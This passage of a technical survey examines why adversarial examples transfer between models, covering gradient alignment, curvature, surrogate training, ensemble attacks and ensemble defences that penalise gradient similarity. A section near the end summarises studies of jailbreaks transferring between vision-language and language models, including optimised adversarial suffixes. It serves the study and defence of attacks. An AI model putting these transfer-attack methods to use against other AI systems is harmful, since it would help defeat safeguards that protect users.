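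The exception was MobileNetV2, whose curvature did not reach a local minimum there. It also gained the least from undertraining and had by far the strongest correlations, from −0.95 to −0.99. One would expect this if alignment predicts transfer well when curvature does not interfere, although one architecture is weak evidence. Across all pairings, a regression on the cosine, its square, the curvature and a constant for each surrogate architecture explained 68% of the variance in accuracy under attack. The constants absorb differences between architectures that neither alignment nor curvature explains, so those two measures account for only part of that 68%.

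### Nearly orthogonal gradients on ImageNet

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues studied three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, using 100 ImageNet images that all five networks classified correctly. Untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, usually transferred when the perturbation was large, even though the cosines between these networks' gradients were near zero. The table gives each perturbation's root mean square size over all pixel values, which are on a scale from 0 to 255.

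| Perturbation | Size | Images that fooled the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised on another network, small | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0 to 16% |
| One step along another network's gradient | 23 to 24 | 75 to 93% |
| Optimised on another network, large | 23 to 24 | 61 to 95% |
| Random noise | 24 | 14 to 33% |

Interpreting a cosine near zero requires knowing what cosine unrelated gradients would produce. The squared cosines between a random direction in $d$ dimensions and each of $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$ and a typical cosine has magnitude $1/\sqrt{d}$. This gives the chance level of about 0.003 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Smaller images have a higher chance level, 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and 0.036 for 28 by 28 digits, so a cosine of 0.05 is less than three times the chance level on CIFAR-10.

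Averaging over images makes it easier to distinguish alignment from chance, because the cosines of unrelated gradients are as often negative as positive and tend to cancel. Their average over 100 ImageNet images would typically lie within 0.0003 of zero. However, this calculation assumes that every direction is equally likely. If both models' gradients concentrate on the object or on coarse patterns, they vary in fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and the true chance level is higher. A more realistic baseline would be the cosine between one model's gradient at one image and the other model's gradient at a different image.

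A cosine above chance shows that two models have something in common, but whether an attack succeeds also depends on how large a perturbation is allowed. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an optimised perturbation of size 1.25 was enough to fool a typical network on every image when the attacker had that network's weights. If a straight step along the network's own gradient would need to be about as long, a step along another network's gradient would need a size of $1.25/\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. At size 23, a cosine of 0.054 would be enough, so gradients that look orthogonal may still be aligned enough for the attack to transfer. At size 2, the cosine would have to be 0.63, which fits the poor transfer of the small perturbations. Most recent work uses an L-infinity limit of 16/255, which caps the size at 16, so the cosine would have to be at least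 0.08.

Random noise of size 24 moves an image by only about 0.06 along a network's gradient, a twentieth of the distance needed to fool it. By this first-order arithmetic, the noise should fool the networks on almost no images, yet it fooled them on 14 to 33%. Some of the errors at this perturbation size must therefore come from effects that the slope at the clean image does not capture.

Liu and colleagues found a more direct sign of this by mapping the labels that the five networks gave to points in a plane through one image. One axis was VGG-16's gradient and the other was a random direction perpendicular to it. The boundaries around the correct label had similar shapes in all five networks, and every network reached a wrong label sooner along the gradient than along the random direction. This held even when the image moved against the gradient, which to first order should favour the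 correct label. The networks thus seem to share directions along which their outputs change quickly, whether the image moves forwards or backwards. That fits both the curvature argument and the many shared adversarial directions that Tramèr and colleagues found, though the map covers only one image.

Unstable gradients may also make models look less aligned than they are. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) added random changes of at most 1/255 to images and measured the cosine between each model's gradients before and after. The average was 0.64 for a standard ResNet-50, 0.36 for the vision transformer Swin-B, and 0.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They describe each gradient as a stable signal plus noise and estimate the signal-to-noise ratio $\rho$, the squared length of the signal divided by that of the noise.

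If the noise in two models is unrelated, it adds to the length of both gradients but contributes nothing on average to their dot product. The measured cosine is then approximately

$$\cos\theta_{\text{measured}} \approx \cos\theta_{\text{signal}}\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho_s}{1+\rho_s}}\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho_t}{1+\rho_t}}$$

Jiang and Chen estimate $\rho$ at 1.0 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.2 for Swin-B. For that pair, the measured cosine would be only 0.29 times the cosine between the signals, so a measured cosine of 0.05 would correspond to 0.17 between the signals. An attack with a budget of 16/255 moves the image well beyond the scale of this noise, so the cosine between the signals may better predict whether the attack transfers.

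### Targeted attacks

Everything so far concerns untargeted attacks, which succeed if the target model outputs any of the 999 wrong ImageNet labels. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the one label the attacker chose in advance. Liu and colleagues found that the surrogate always gave optimised targeted images the chosen label, while the other networks did so between 0 and 4% of the time. Raising the perturbation size from about 23 to 31 barely improved transfer.

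The cosines that Liu and colleagues measured are also less relevant to targeted attacks. A targeted attack lowers the loss for the chosen label, so its transfer depends on how well the models' gradients for that label align. The same change to an image might weaken the correct label in two models but strengthen a different wrong label in each. When two of the networks both misclassified an image made by an untargeted attack on VGG-16, they gave it the same wrong label in only 13 to 40% of cases, though this is far more than chance would give with 999 wrong labels.

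A single gradient step is especially unsuited to targeted attacks. In the plane that Liu and colleagues mapped, no network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, so most labels were out of reach even on VGG-16, whose gradient defined the plane. Optimising against four networks at once worked much better, and a fifth network assigned the attacker's chosen label to 11 to 46% of the images. These perturbations were larger, at about size 30, but single-network attacks of that size almost never transferred their labels.

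Targeted attacks may fail to transfer partly because of the attack itself. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (2020) reports that the gradient shrinks during a targeted attack, which makes successive updates too similar when the attacker uses momentum. Wang and colleagues allow 300 iterations for targeted attacks in their 2026 benchmark and only 10 for untargeted ones. A low targeted success rate after a few steps is therefore weak evidence of poor alignment.

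### Alignment along the path of an attack

Two models' gradients have a single average cosine on clean images, but the transfer rate between the models depends heavily on the attack. Wang and colleagues' benchmark mainly tests attacks built on a ResNet-50 against three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. Against VGG-16, adding momentum raises the success rate of iterated FGSM from 36.5% to 57.9%. Reverse adversarial perturbation, which looks for points where the surrogate's loss stays high even after the worst small change nearby, reaches 87.8%. Both networks' gradients at the clean images are the same in all three cases, so the clean-image cosine can at best rank pairs of models under a single attack.

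Measured transfer also depends on how researchers count successes. The benchmark counts every misclassified image, even those the target would have got wrong without an attack. Against its adversarially trained target, FGSM, iterated FGSM and the momentum attack all score between 39.7 and 40.6%, which suggests that ordinary errors make up much of the total. Jiang and Chen note that restricting the count to images the models classify correctly changes success rates by whole percentage points. Correlations with alignment may therefore not be comparable across studies that count differently.

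Jiang and Chen also measured alignment directly while changing the attack. They studied input diversity, a common technique that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient at each step. The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images, ten steps of the momentum attack and a budget of 16/255. With a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, input diversity raised the average success rate on four other architectures from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7%.

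They compared the signs of the surrogate's and target's gradients on 500 clean images to see whether alignment changed in the same way. Their measure is the share of pixel values on which the signs agree minus the share on which they disagree. Input diversity raised this measure by an average of 0.0053 for standard surrogates, and the increase was clear in all three surrogate-target pairs. For adversarially trained surrogates, the measure fell by an average of 0.0004. The change was negative in eight of nine pairs, but it was larger than twice its standard error in only two of the nine.

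These changes are tiny. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an increase of 0.0053 means the signs agree on about 400 more of them, and a decrease of 0.0004 means they agree on about 30 fewer. Jiang and Chen do not claim that the decrease explains a drop in success of ten points or more. Their measurement also averages the surrogate's gradient over 20 random transformations, while the attack uses one per step.

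Alignment was more informative when measured at every step of the attack. Across eight pairs, measurements were compared on how well they distinguished the images where input diversity changed the outcome. The change in alignment at the clean image did not distinguish them, with a median correlation of 0.02 and no significant result in any pair. Average alignment over the ten steps had a median correlation of 0.22 and was significant in all eight pairs. In every pair, this average also rose or fell with the overall success rate.

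A correlation of 0.22 corresponds to only about 5% of the variance between images, so even alignment along the path predicts the outcome for a particular image poorly. The target's margin, which measures how far the target is from changing its answer, was a better predictor when summed over the path, with a median correlation of 0.34. But the margin is almost the outcome itself, so its higher correlation is weak evidence about the cause.

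### Does alignment cause transfer?

The correlations don't establish whether alignment itself makes attacks transfer. Training for longer or with stronger regularisation can together change a model's alignment with other models, the size of its gradients and the smoothness of its loss. One way to test for a causal effect is to train models for high or low alignment.

*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) trained 16 pairs of LeNets, small convolutional networks, on MNIST. Training pushed the two networks in each pair towards either parallel or orthogonal Jacobians, the matrices of each output's derivatives with respect to each pixel. Under an iterated sign attack, the median transfer rate was about 92% for the eight parallel pairs and about 17% for the eight orthogonal ones. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020)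 reports that models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also became more robust to transferred attacks as training reduced the alignment of their gradients.

The gap between 92% and 17% is too large to dismiss, but it overstates what decorrelation would achieve in practice, because ordinary networks are not trained to have parallel Jacobians. The fair comparison is between orthogonal pairs and pairs trained for neither property. Extra training terms can also shrink the gradients or make the loss rougher, and attacks built on a rough surrogate transfer poorly whatever its alignment. To isolate the effect of the angle, researchers would need to compare pairs of models with matched gradient sizes and smoothness but different cosines. They do not appear to have published such a comparison.

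Another approach is to keep both models fixed and change only the direction of the attack. Jiang and Chen's experiment does this with input diversity, which leaves both models' weights unchanged. The change in success therefore cannot be due to the target's gradient size or smoothness. But resizing also changes how much the attack's direction varies from step to step, so the experiment does not isolate alignment either.

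*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* reports the cleanest intervention, an experiment with partly random gradient signs. It kept the classifier and the budget fixed and varied only how well the step agreed with the classifier's gradient. Misclassification rose sharply as more of the important signs became correct, which is good evidence that this agreement causes errors. The experiment involved no surrogate, so it cannot show how much of the difference in transfer between real pairs of models comes from their alignment.

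## What makes two models' gradients alike?

The input gradients of two separately trained ImageNet classifiers usually have a cosine similarity of only a few hundredths, which is still roughly ten times that of unrelated directions. Ordinary classifiers aren't trained to have similar gradients, so the similarity must come from what they share, such as data, architecture or training method.

### Fragile features in the data

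Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace transfer to the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive, so that it helps to predict the label. A useful feature is non-robust if small changes to the image can reverse this relationship:

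$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

A faint texture that happens to be more common in photographs of cats could be such a feature. Training for accuracy alone does not penalise a network for using it.

If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of features, $\sum_k w_k f_k(x)$, its gradient is $\sum_k w_k \nabla f_k(x)$. Fragile features respond strongly to small pixel changes, so they contribute large terms. Two models that rely on the same fragile features have those terms in common, even if they differ in everything else.

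Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by relabelling a dataset. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked another class, and altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. They gave the altered image that class as its label, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

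In a stricter version, the new label was always the next class in the list. A network that learned from the visible content would then label most test images as the following class and get almost all of them wrong. The new network still classified 43.7% of test images correctly, so the small perturbations must have contained patterns that predict the true class in ordinary images. Architectures that learned more from a dataset of this kind built with a ResNet-50 were also easier to fool with adversarial images from a ResNet-50. That fits the theory, although the comparison covered only five architectures and did not measure gradients.

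Some adversarial examples do not rely on fragile features that models share. In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and networks trained on these images learned nothing useful about ordinary ones. Shared fragile features may therefore explain why some adversarial examples transfer, but not why adversarial examples exist.

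### Architecture

A network's architecture affects which features it learns easily. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* compares ordinary ImageNet models under PGD with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Attacks computed on a ResNet-50 fooled a separately trained ResNet-50 on 61.5% of the images, VGG-19 on 43.5% and a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16, on 21.5%. Attacks computed on a larger transformer, ViT-B/16, fooled ViT-S/16 on 44.6% and the ResNet-50 on 19.7%. They fooled Swin, a transformer of a different design, on only 21.2%, so attacks don't necessarily transfer well between two models just because both are transformers.

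Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk (2021) studied the same divide in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*. They found that attacks seldom transferred between vision transformers and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, though nobody had trained the models to have dissimilar gradients. An ensemble with one model of each kind therefore resisted black-box attacks well. They then attacked both models together with steps of the form

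$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(a_C\, g_C + a_T\, \varphi \odot g_T\big)\Big)$$

where $g_C$ and $g_T$ are the gradients of the convolutional network and the transformer, $a_C$ and $a_T$ are weights, and $\varphi$ is a map of where the transformer's attention falls, multiplied in pixel by pixel. This attack fooled both models, and Mahmood and colleagues concluded that the ensemble was not secure against a white-box attacker. The two models behaved like the earlier toy pair that used different pixels, with few shared weaknesses but plenty of room in the budget to exploit both.

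Architecture may not fully explain the low transfer. In the Model Alignment experiments, the convolutional networks trained on images that were only cropped, resized and flipped. The transformers trained for more than three times as long, with label smoothing and images blended from several others. Such changes to the training data also lower gradient alignment.

### Training data and labels

Szegedy and colleagues had already found in 2013 that attacks transferred less well when two networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, varied the training data more systematically. They trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with four common forms of data augmentation:

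- Cutout blanks out a random region of each image.
- Mixup averages two images and their labels.
- CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion.
- Label smoothing leaves the image alone but moves some of the probability from the correct label to the others.

All four augmentations reduced the surrogate's alignment with ordinary CIFAR-10 models. Cutout, the only one that does not change the labels, reduced it least, and made almost no difference on ImageNette. The table combines Zhang and colleagues' measurements for ResNet-18 surrogates and VGG-16 targets on CIFAR-10. When both models were trained without augmentation, the average cosine similarity between their gradients was 0.141.

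| Augmentation | Cosine, surrogate only | Cosine, target only | Cosine, both | Attack success, target only | Attack success, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 0.103 | 0.135 | 0.140 | 76% | 79% |
| CutMix | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.064 | 79% | 55% |
| Mixup | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.160 | 69% | 54% |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 72% | 47% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of alignment to a mismatch in training distributions, which should make two models' gradients less similar. The Mixup results fit this explanation well, because alignment recovers fully when both models use Mixup. But mismatch can't explain why two label-smoothed models are less aligned with each other than a label-smoothed surrogate is with an ordinary target, so label smoothing must also affect the gradients in some other way.

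The attack results are harder to reconcile with the idea that alignment decides transfer. When only the target's training changed, the cosine similarity between its gradients and those of an ordinary surrogate ranged from 0.014 to 0.135, yet the attack succeeded 69 to 79% of the time. A Mixup surrogate was four times as aligned with a Mixup target as an ordinary surrogate was, but its attacks succeeded less often. Mixup mostly made the CIFAR-10 models' losses rougher, which may have outweighed the better alignment. Lowering alignment by changing the target's training data therefore may not reduce transfer.

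Augmenting the surrogate's data, by contrast, reliably made attacks transfer less well. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, attacks made on an ordinary surrogate fooled an ordinary VGG-16 71.4% of the time. The heaviest Mixup reduced this to 27.6% and the heaviest CutMix to 15.7%. The augmentations that helped a model most on new images tended to make it a poor surrogate, contrary to the view that models that generalise better produce more transferable attacks.

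### Why slightly robust surrogates transfer best

As the budget used in adversarial training grows, attacks built on the surrogate transfer better at first and then worse. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern the "transferability circuit". It also appeared on commercial image-recognition services. At an attack budget of 16/255, images built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled Alibaba's service 52.2% of the time, compared with 82.6% for a mildly robust surrogate and 60.0% for a more robust one.

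To explain the pattern, Zhang and colleagues measured the surrogate's smoothness as well as its alignment with the target. They used the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixels, and averaged it over images. This eigenvalue is the loss's curvature in its most curved direction, so a lower average means a smoother model. The measure describes the loss only near real images and is practical to compute, whereas the bounds in *TRS* use a constant that must hold over the whole input space.

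Adversarial training smooths the loss because it penalises curvature. If the loss is already at a local minimum with respect to the image, its slope is zero, and the worst change within an L2 budget $\varepsilon$ raises it by about

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y) - L(x, y) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest eigenvalue. Keeping the loss low on attacked images therefore requires a small $\sigma$. In the experiments, most of the smoothing happened at small training budgets, while alignment with ordinary targets declined gradually. A little adversarial training thus gains a lot of smoothness for a small loss of alignment. With more, the model can hardly become smoother but its alignment keeps falling.

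The reason alignment falls is less certain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger training perturbations push the images further from natural ones, so they match the target's training data less closely. Another explanation, based on the theory of non-robust features, is that strong adversarial training teaches a model to ignore fragile features that ordinary targets still use. Both explanations predict the same decline, so the measurements cannot distinguish between them.

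With the target held fixed, the correlation between alignment and attack success across all the training methods ranged from 0.59 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.72 to 0.86 on ImageNette. For smoothness, the correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.77 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.41 to 0.63 on ImageNette. Together, alignment and smoothness explained 69 to 92% of the variance in success, depending on the target and the attack budget. The balance between them also shifted with the budget, as the first-order calculation predicts. For a DenseNet-121 target on CIFAR-10, raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 lowered the correlation with alignment from 0.88 to 0.59 and raised the correlation with smoothness from 0.42 to 0.70. The shift was much weaker on ImageNette.

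### Combining smoothness with alignment

A training method can smooth the loss without altering the images. Input gradient regularisation adds the length of the input gradient, $\lambda\|\nabla_x L\|_2$, to the training loss. Jacobian regularisation does the same with the derivatives of the model's raw scores. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) works on the weights, choosing ones that keep the loss low even after the worst small change to them:

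$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\theta'-\theta\|_2\le\rho} L(\theta')$$

In practice, SAM takes one step uphill from the current weights, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights.

Input gradient regularisation nearly isolates the effect of smoothness. It left the average cosine similarity between the input gradients of a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG-16 target on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged, at 0.139 instead of 0.141. Yet the attack's success rate on the VGG-16 rose from 71.4% to 93.2% at a budget of 8/255. At 4/255, where smoothness should matter less, the rate rose from 42.3% to 55.6% on the VGG-16 and fell on a DenseNet-121. A surrogate can therefore produce attacks that transfer much better without its gradients becoming more aligned with the target's on clean images.

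Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) smoothed the CIFAR-10 models much less than the two input penalties did, but it raised the cosine similarity between models' gradients to 0.196. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a SAM-trained model acts like an average of many models, though they call this speculative. Attacks from SAM surrogates transferred better than attacks from surrogates trained with input gradient regularisation in nearly every CIFAR-10 comparison, but worse in nearly every ImageNette comparison, so neither smoothness nor gradient similarity always matters more.

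Combining SAM with Jacobian regularisation raised the cosine further, to 0.219. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 4/255, attacks from this surrogate fooled VGG-16 70.1% of the time, compared with 64.3% for SAM alone, 65.8% for Jacobian regularisation alone and 42.3% for ordinary training. On ImageNette at 8/255, the combination raised success against MobileNetV2 from 18.3% to 73.1%. SAM with input gradient regularisation had the highest success rate against Alibaba's service, 93.4%, but its rate against Amazon's was only 28.4%, up from 13.4% for an ordinary surrogate.

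SAM also helps to explain the poor transfer from vision transformers. Zhang and colleagues compared two public ViT-B/16 models on ImageNet. One was pretrained on a larger dataset and then fine-tuned with heavy augmentation, and the other was trained from scratch with SAM. The SAM model was less accurate (80.2% against 84.5%), but its attacks succeeded 11 to 32 percentage points more often on all six convolutional targets. This shows that architecture alone does not determine a vision transformer's transfer rate, but not how much of the improvement came from SAM, because the two models differed in several ways.

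### How attackers find shared directions

An attacker who cannot see the target can still look for gradient directions that many models share. Averaging the gradients of several surrogates is the simplest way, because the components they share add up while the rest partly cancel. Suppose that $M$ surrogates have gradients of equal length, and that the cosine between any two of them, and between each of them and the target, is $c$. The cosine between their average and the target's gradient is then

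$$\cos\theta_M = \frac{c\sqrt{M}}{\sqrt{1+(M-1)\,c}}$$

With $c = 0.05$, one surrogate gives a cosine of 0.05, four give 0.093 and sixteen give 0.151. As the number of surrogates grows, the cosine approaches $\sqrt{c}$, or about 0.22. Gradients that are almost orthogonal in pairs can therefore add up to a useful direction if their cosines are consistently positive. Low pairwise alignment raises the number of surrogates an attacker needs but doesn't rule the attack out.

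Real surrogates are less uniform, and one with large gradients can dominate a plain average. In *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead stack the surrogates' gradients into a matrix and use singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of them. They step along a weighted sum of these directions, recompute the gradients at the new point and weight the models according to how they respond. They tested the method with two convolutional networks and two transformers as surrogates and a budget of 8/255. It fooled eight unseen ImageNet models 44.1% of the time on average, compared with 18.4% for plain averaging and 38.3% for the best earlier method tested.

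The role of alignment in this improvement is unclear. Ma and colleagues state that their method gives more weight to models whose gradients agree more with the others, but their formula uses the reciprocal of the average cosine, which gives those models less weight. Their tests of individual components on CIFAR-10 suggest this weighting matters little. The decomposition alone raised average success on unseen models from 13.0% to 31.7%, and the remaining components brought it to 40.3%.

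Model Alignment tunes a single surrogate towards a second model's predictions in one extra epoch of training. Tuning a ResNet-50 towards a ResNet-18 raised the cosine similarity between their gradients from 0.043 to 0.096 and the attack success rate against VGG-19 from 43.5% to 67.9%. The largest eigenvalue of the surrogate's Hessian also fell, from 4.16 to 1.25, so greater smoothness could account for much of the gain.

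Other results in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* suggest that imitating the second model is not the main cause. Tuning a ViT-B/16 towards a ResNet-50 raised attack success by 13 points against a ResNet-50 but by 37 against the small transformer ViT-S/16. Tuning a ResNet-50 towards a ViT-B/16 slightly lowered success even against ViT-B/16. The transformers' training had also used blended images, which tuning dropped, and dropping them could have raised attack success whichever model the transformers imitated.

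A related approach simulates the differences between models instead of training towards a particular one. In *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) look for image changes that still work when the surrogate's weights and internal features vary. Using a single surrogate, they report a success rate 19.1 percentage points above the best previous method, even counting methods that use several surrogates.

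Attackers can also suppress gradient components that seem peculiar to the surrogate. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this inside vision transformers. It shrinks the gradients of channels that largely duplicate one another, and of extra tokens that some transformers use to learn from another model. It also strengthens the low and middle frequencies of the image, which transformers trained on the same data tend to rely on. Compared with a strong earlier attack, this improved average success by 7.2% on unseen transformers and by 2.3% on convolutional networks. The method selects the components to suppress using the surrogate alone, so better transfer is only indirect evidence that it keeps the directions that models share.

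### Vision-language and language models

For models that process text, or images and text together, researchers have measured transfer much more often than gradient alignment. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images to make open models comply with harmful requests. The images worked on the models used to optimise them but almost never on others, even when several models were used at once. They transferred partially between versions of the same model saved at different points in training, and between models with the same starting weights and slightly different training data. This fits the evidence from classifiers that similar training matters, but the study measured only whether attacks succeeded and did not compare the models' gradients.

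These attacks have to make the model produce a harmful answer, which takes much more than causing a wrong label, so their failure is weak evidence about simpler attacks on image recognition. The 2026 work on matching image features in closed multimodal models did find a method that transfers, but its one-step proof does not show that alignment explains the full attack.

Language models are harder to attack with gradients because their inputs are discrete tokens. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used gradients to shortlist token replacements and then tested the candidates directly. Suffixes optimised on open models also worked on some closed ones, including GPT-3.5, but rarely on Claude. Zou and colleagues suggested that the suffixes may have transferred to GPT-3.5 partly because their main surrogate, Vicuna, was trained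 on conversations with ChatGPT.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) provides more direct evidence that shared representations help cause transfer. Across 20 open models, jailbreaks transferred better between models that represented harmless prompts similarly. Training one model on another's answers to harmless prompts made transfer more likely, much as Model Alignment does for image classifiers. Similar representations may well produce similar gradients, but the link from gradient alignment to transfer remains an assumption for these models. When two language models split text into different tokens, their input gradients lie in different spaces, so the cosine between them is undefined. Vision-language models share a pixel space, so researchers could compare their image gradients directly, but they do not appear to have tested whether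 those cosines predict which jailbreaks transfer.

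## How are ensembles trained to have different gradients?

Networks trained separately on the same task end up with partly similar input gradients. A defender who trains several networks together can measure this similarity at every training step and penalise it. Researchers proposed the main penalties between 2018 and 2022 and tested them mostly on small images. Later work such as *DRIFT* (2025) applied the idea to input filters instead of whole networks.

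### The shared recipe

Each member of the ensemble keeps its own classification loss, and the defender adds a term $S$ that grows with the similarity of the members' gradients. For $N$ members with losses $L_i$ and input gradients $g_i$, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(x,y) + \lambda\, S(g_1,\dots,g_N)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the defender will give up for lower similarity.

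*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* inserted autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild their input to remove noise, at up to three points in a small digit classifier. Attacks built against the version with all three autoencoders fooled the other versions at very different rates. For each of three attacks, these rates correlated at 0.99 or higher with the cosines between the versions' gradients. The comparison covered only a handful of versions of one network, but it led to the idea of training ensembles directly for low cosines.

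Such training needs second derivatives. To update member $i$, the defender must know how the penalty changes with that member's weights $\theta_i$. The penalty depends on the weights through $g_i$, which is already a derivative of the loss with respect to the image, so

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i} = \left(\frac{\partial^2 L_i}{\partial x\,\partial \theta_i}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial S}{\partial g_i}$$

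The matrix in brackets has one row per pixel value and one column per weight. For a CIFAR-10 image and a network with 270,000 weights, it would have over 800 million entries. Software avoids building it by computing the input gradient with backpropagation, recording that computation, and then backpropagating through the record. By a rough count of passes, this doubles the computation in a training step. It also takes more memory, because the intermediate results of the first backward pass must be kept for the second. Five members form ten pairs but need only five input gradients, and comparing those takes little computation, so the added computation grows mainly with the number of members, not the number of pairs.

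The activation function also matters. A ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so its derivative there is zero. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) found that this leaves many zeros in the input gradients and blocks the penalty's training signal. They switched to leaky ReLUs, which keep a small slope for negative inputs.

### Penalties on the cosine

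The simplest penalty is for a pair of models. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, write out the orthogonality term as

$$S = \cos^2(g_1, g_2)$$

They take the gradient of the probability $p$ of the correct class instead of the loss. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$ and its gradient is $-\nabla p / p$, so this choice reverses and rescales both gradients, which leaves the cosine between them unchanged. The squared cosine is smallest when the gradients are orthogonal. Without the square, training would push the cosine below zero until the gradients pointed in opposite directions.

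Opposite gradients are attractive because a small step that raises one model's loss then lowers the other's. Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the share of all directions that raises both losses to first order. If the gradients are at an angle $\theta$, the share is $(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$, which is a half for identical gradients, a quarter for orthogonal ones and zero for opposite ones.

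Kariyappa and Qureshi accordingly penalise the signed cosine. They would like to lower the largest cosine between any two members, but a maximum depends on only one pair at a time and is slow to minimise. Their Gradient Alignment Loss (GAL) is a smooth approximation to it:

$$\text{GAL} = \log \sum_{i<j} \exp\big(\cos(g_i, g_j)\big)$$

GAL gives more weight to more similar pairs of gradients. However, cosines lie between $-1$ and 1, so the most similar pair gets at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of the least similar. When all the cosines are close together, GAL behaves more like an average than a maximum.

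At its minimum, every pair of gradients has the same cosine, $-1/(N-1)$, and the normalised gradients add up to zero. Their tips form a regular simplex, which is a straight line for two members, an equilateral triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. For any perturbation, the normalised first-order changes in loss also add up to zero, so no perturbation can raise every member's loss to first order.

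Adam and Speciel object that this is stricter than necessary. For three members, any layout whose pairwise angles add up to 360 degrees, such as 100, 120 and 140, has the same property. They also note that the simplex approaches an orthogonal layout as the ensemble grows, with a pairwise cosine of $-0.25$ for five members and $-0.05$ for 21. Since they expect independently trained models to have roughly orthogonal gradients anyway, they conclude that the penalty achieves little in large ensembles. Their premise is too strong for small images, where ordinary digit classifiers have gradient cosines around 0.2.

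*TRS* rejects the signed cosine for a different reason. If two members' gradients are opposite at an image, the members respond in contradictory ways to every small change, which the paper expects to make them behave erratically. It averages the absolute cosine over all pairs instead:

$$S_{\text{sim}} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(g_i, g_j)\big|$$

The absolute value of the cosine favours the same arrangement of gradients as the squared cosine, but its slope is different. At a cosine of 0.05, the slope of the absolute value is 1, while the slope of the square is only 0.1. Penalising the absolute value therefore still has a strong effect on gradients that are already nearly orthogonal, whereas penalising the square mainly affects pairs that are still well aligned.

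### Negative correlation

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble*, compare each member with the ensemble as a whole. Let $c_i$ be the cosine between member $i$'s gradient and the average gradient of all members. Their direction penalty is

$$S_{\text{dir}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i \sum_{j\ne i} c_j$$

It is low when a member points away from the average while the others point towards it. A second penalty concerns the lengths of the gradients, with $\bar g$ as their average length:

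$$S_{\text{len}} = \frac{1}{N\bar g^2}\sum_i \big(\|g_i\|-\bar g\big)\sum_{j\ne i}\big(\|g_j\|-\bar g\big)$$

Gradient length matters because a target with long gradients is easy to attack. Adam and colleagues trained digit classifiers to have gradients of chosen lengths. Attacks built on a model with gradients of length 0.1 fooled a model with gradients of length 7 about 77% of the time, but attacks built on the second model fooled the first only 14% of the time. Between models with gradient lengths of 0.1 and 0.5, 82% of attacks transferred in each direction.

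Luo and colleagues want the lengths to be balanced, so that an attacker cannot succeed by targeting the few members with the longest gradients. As written, though, their formula rewards the opposite. Deviations from an average add up to zero, so the inner sum equals minus member $i$'s own deviation, and the penalty becomes

$$S_{\text{len}} = -\frac{1}{N\bar g^2}\sum_i \big(\|g_i\|-\bar g\big)^2$$

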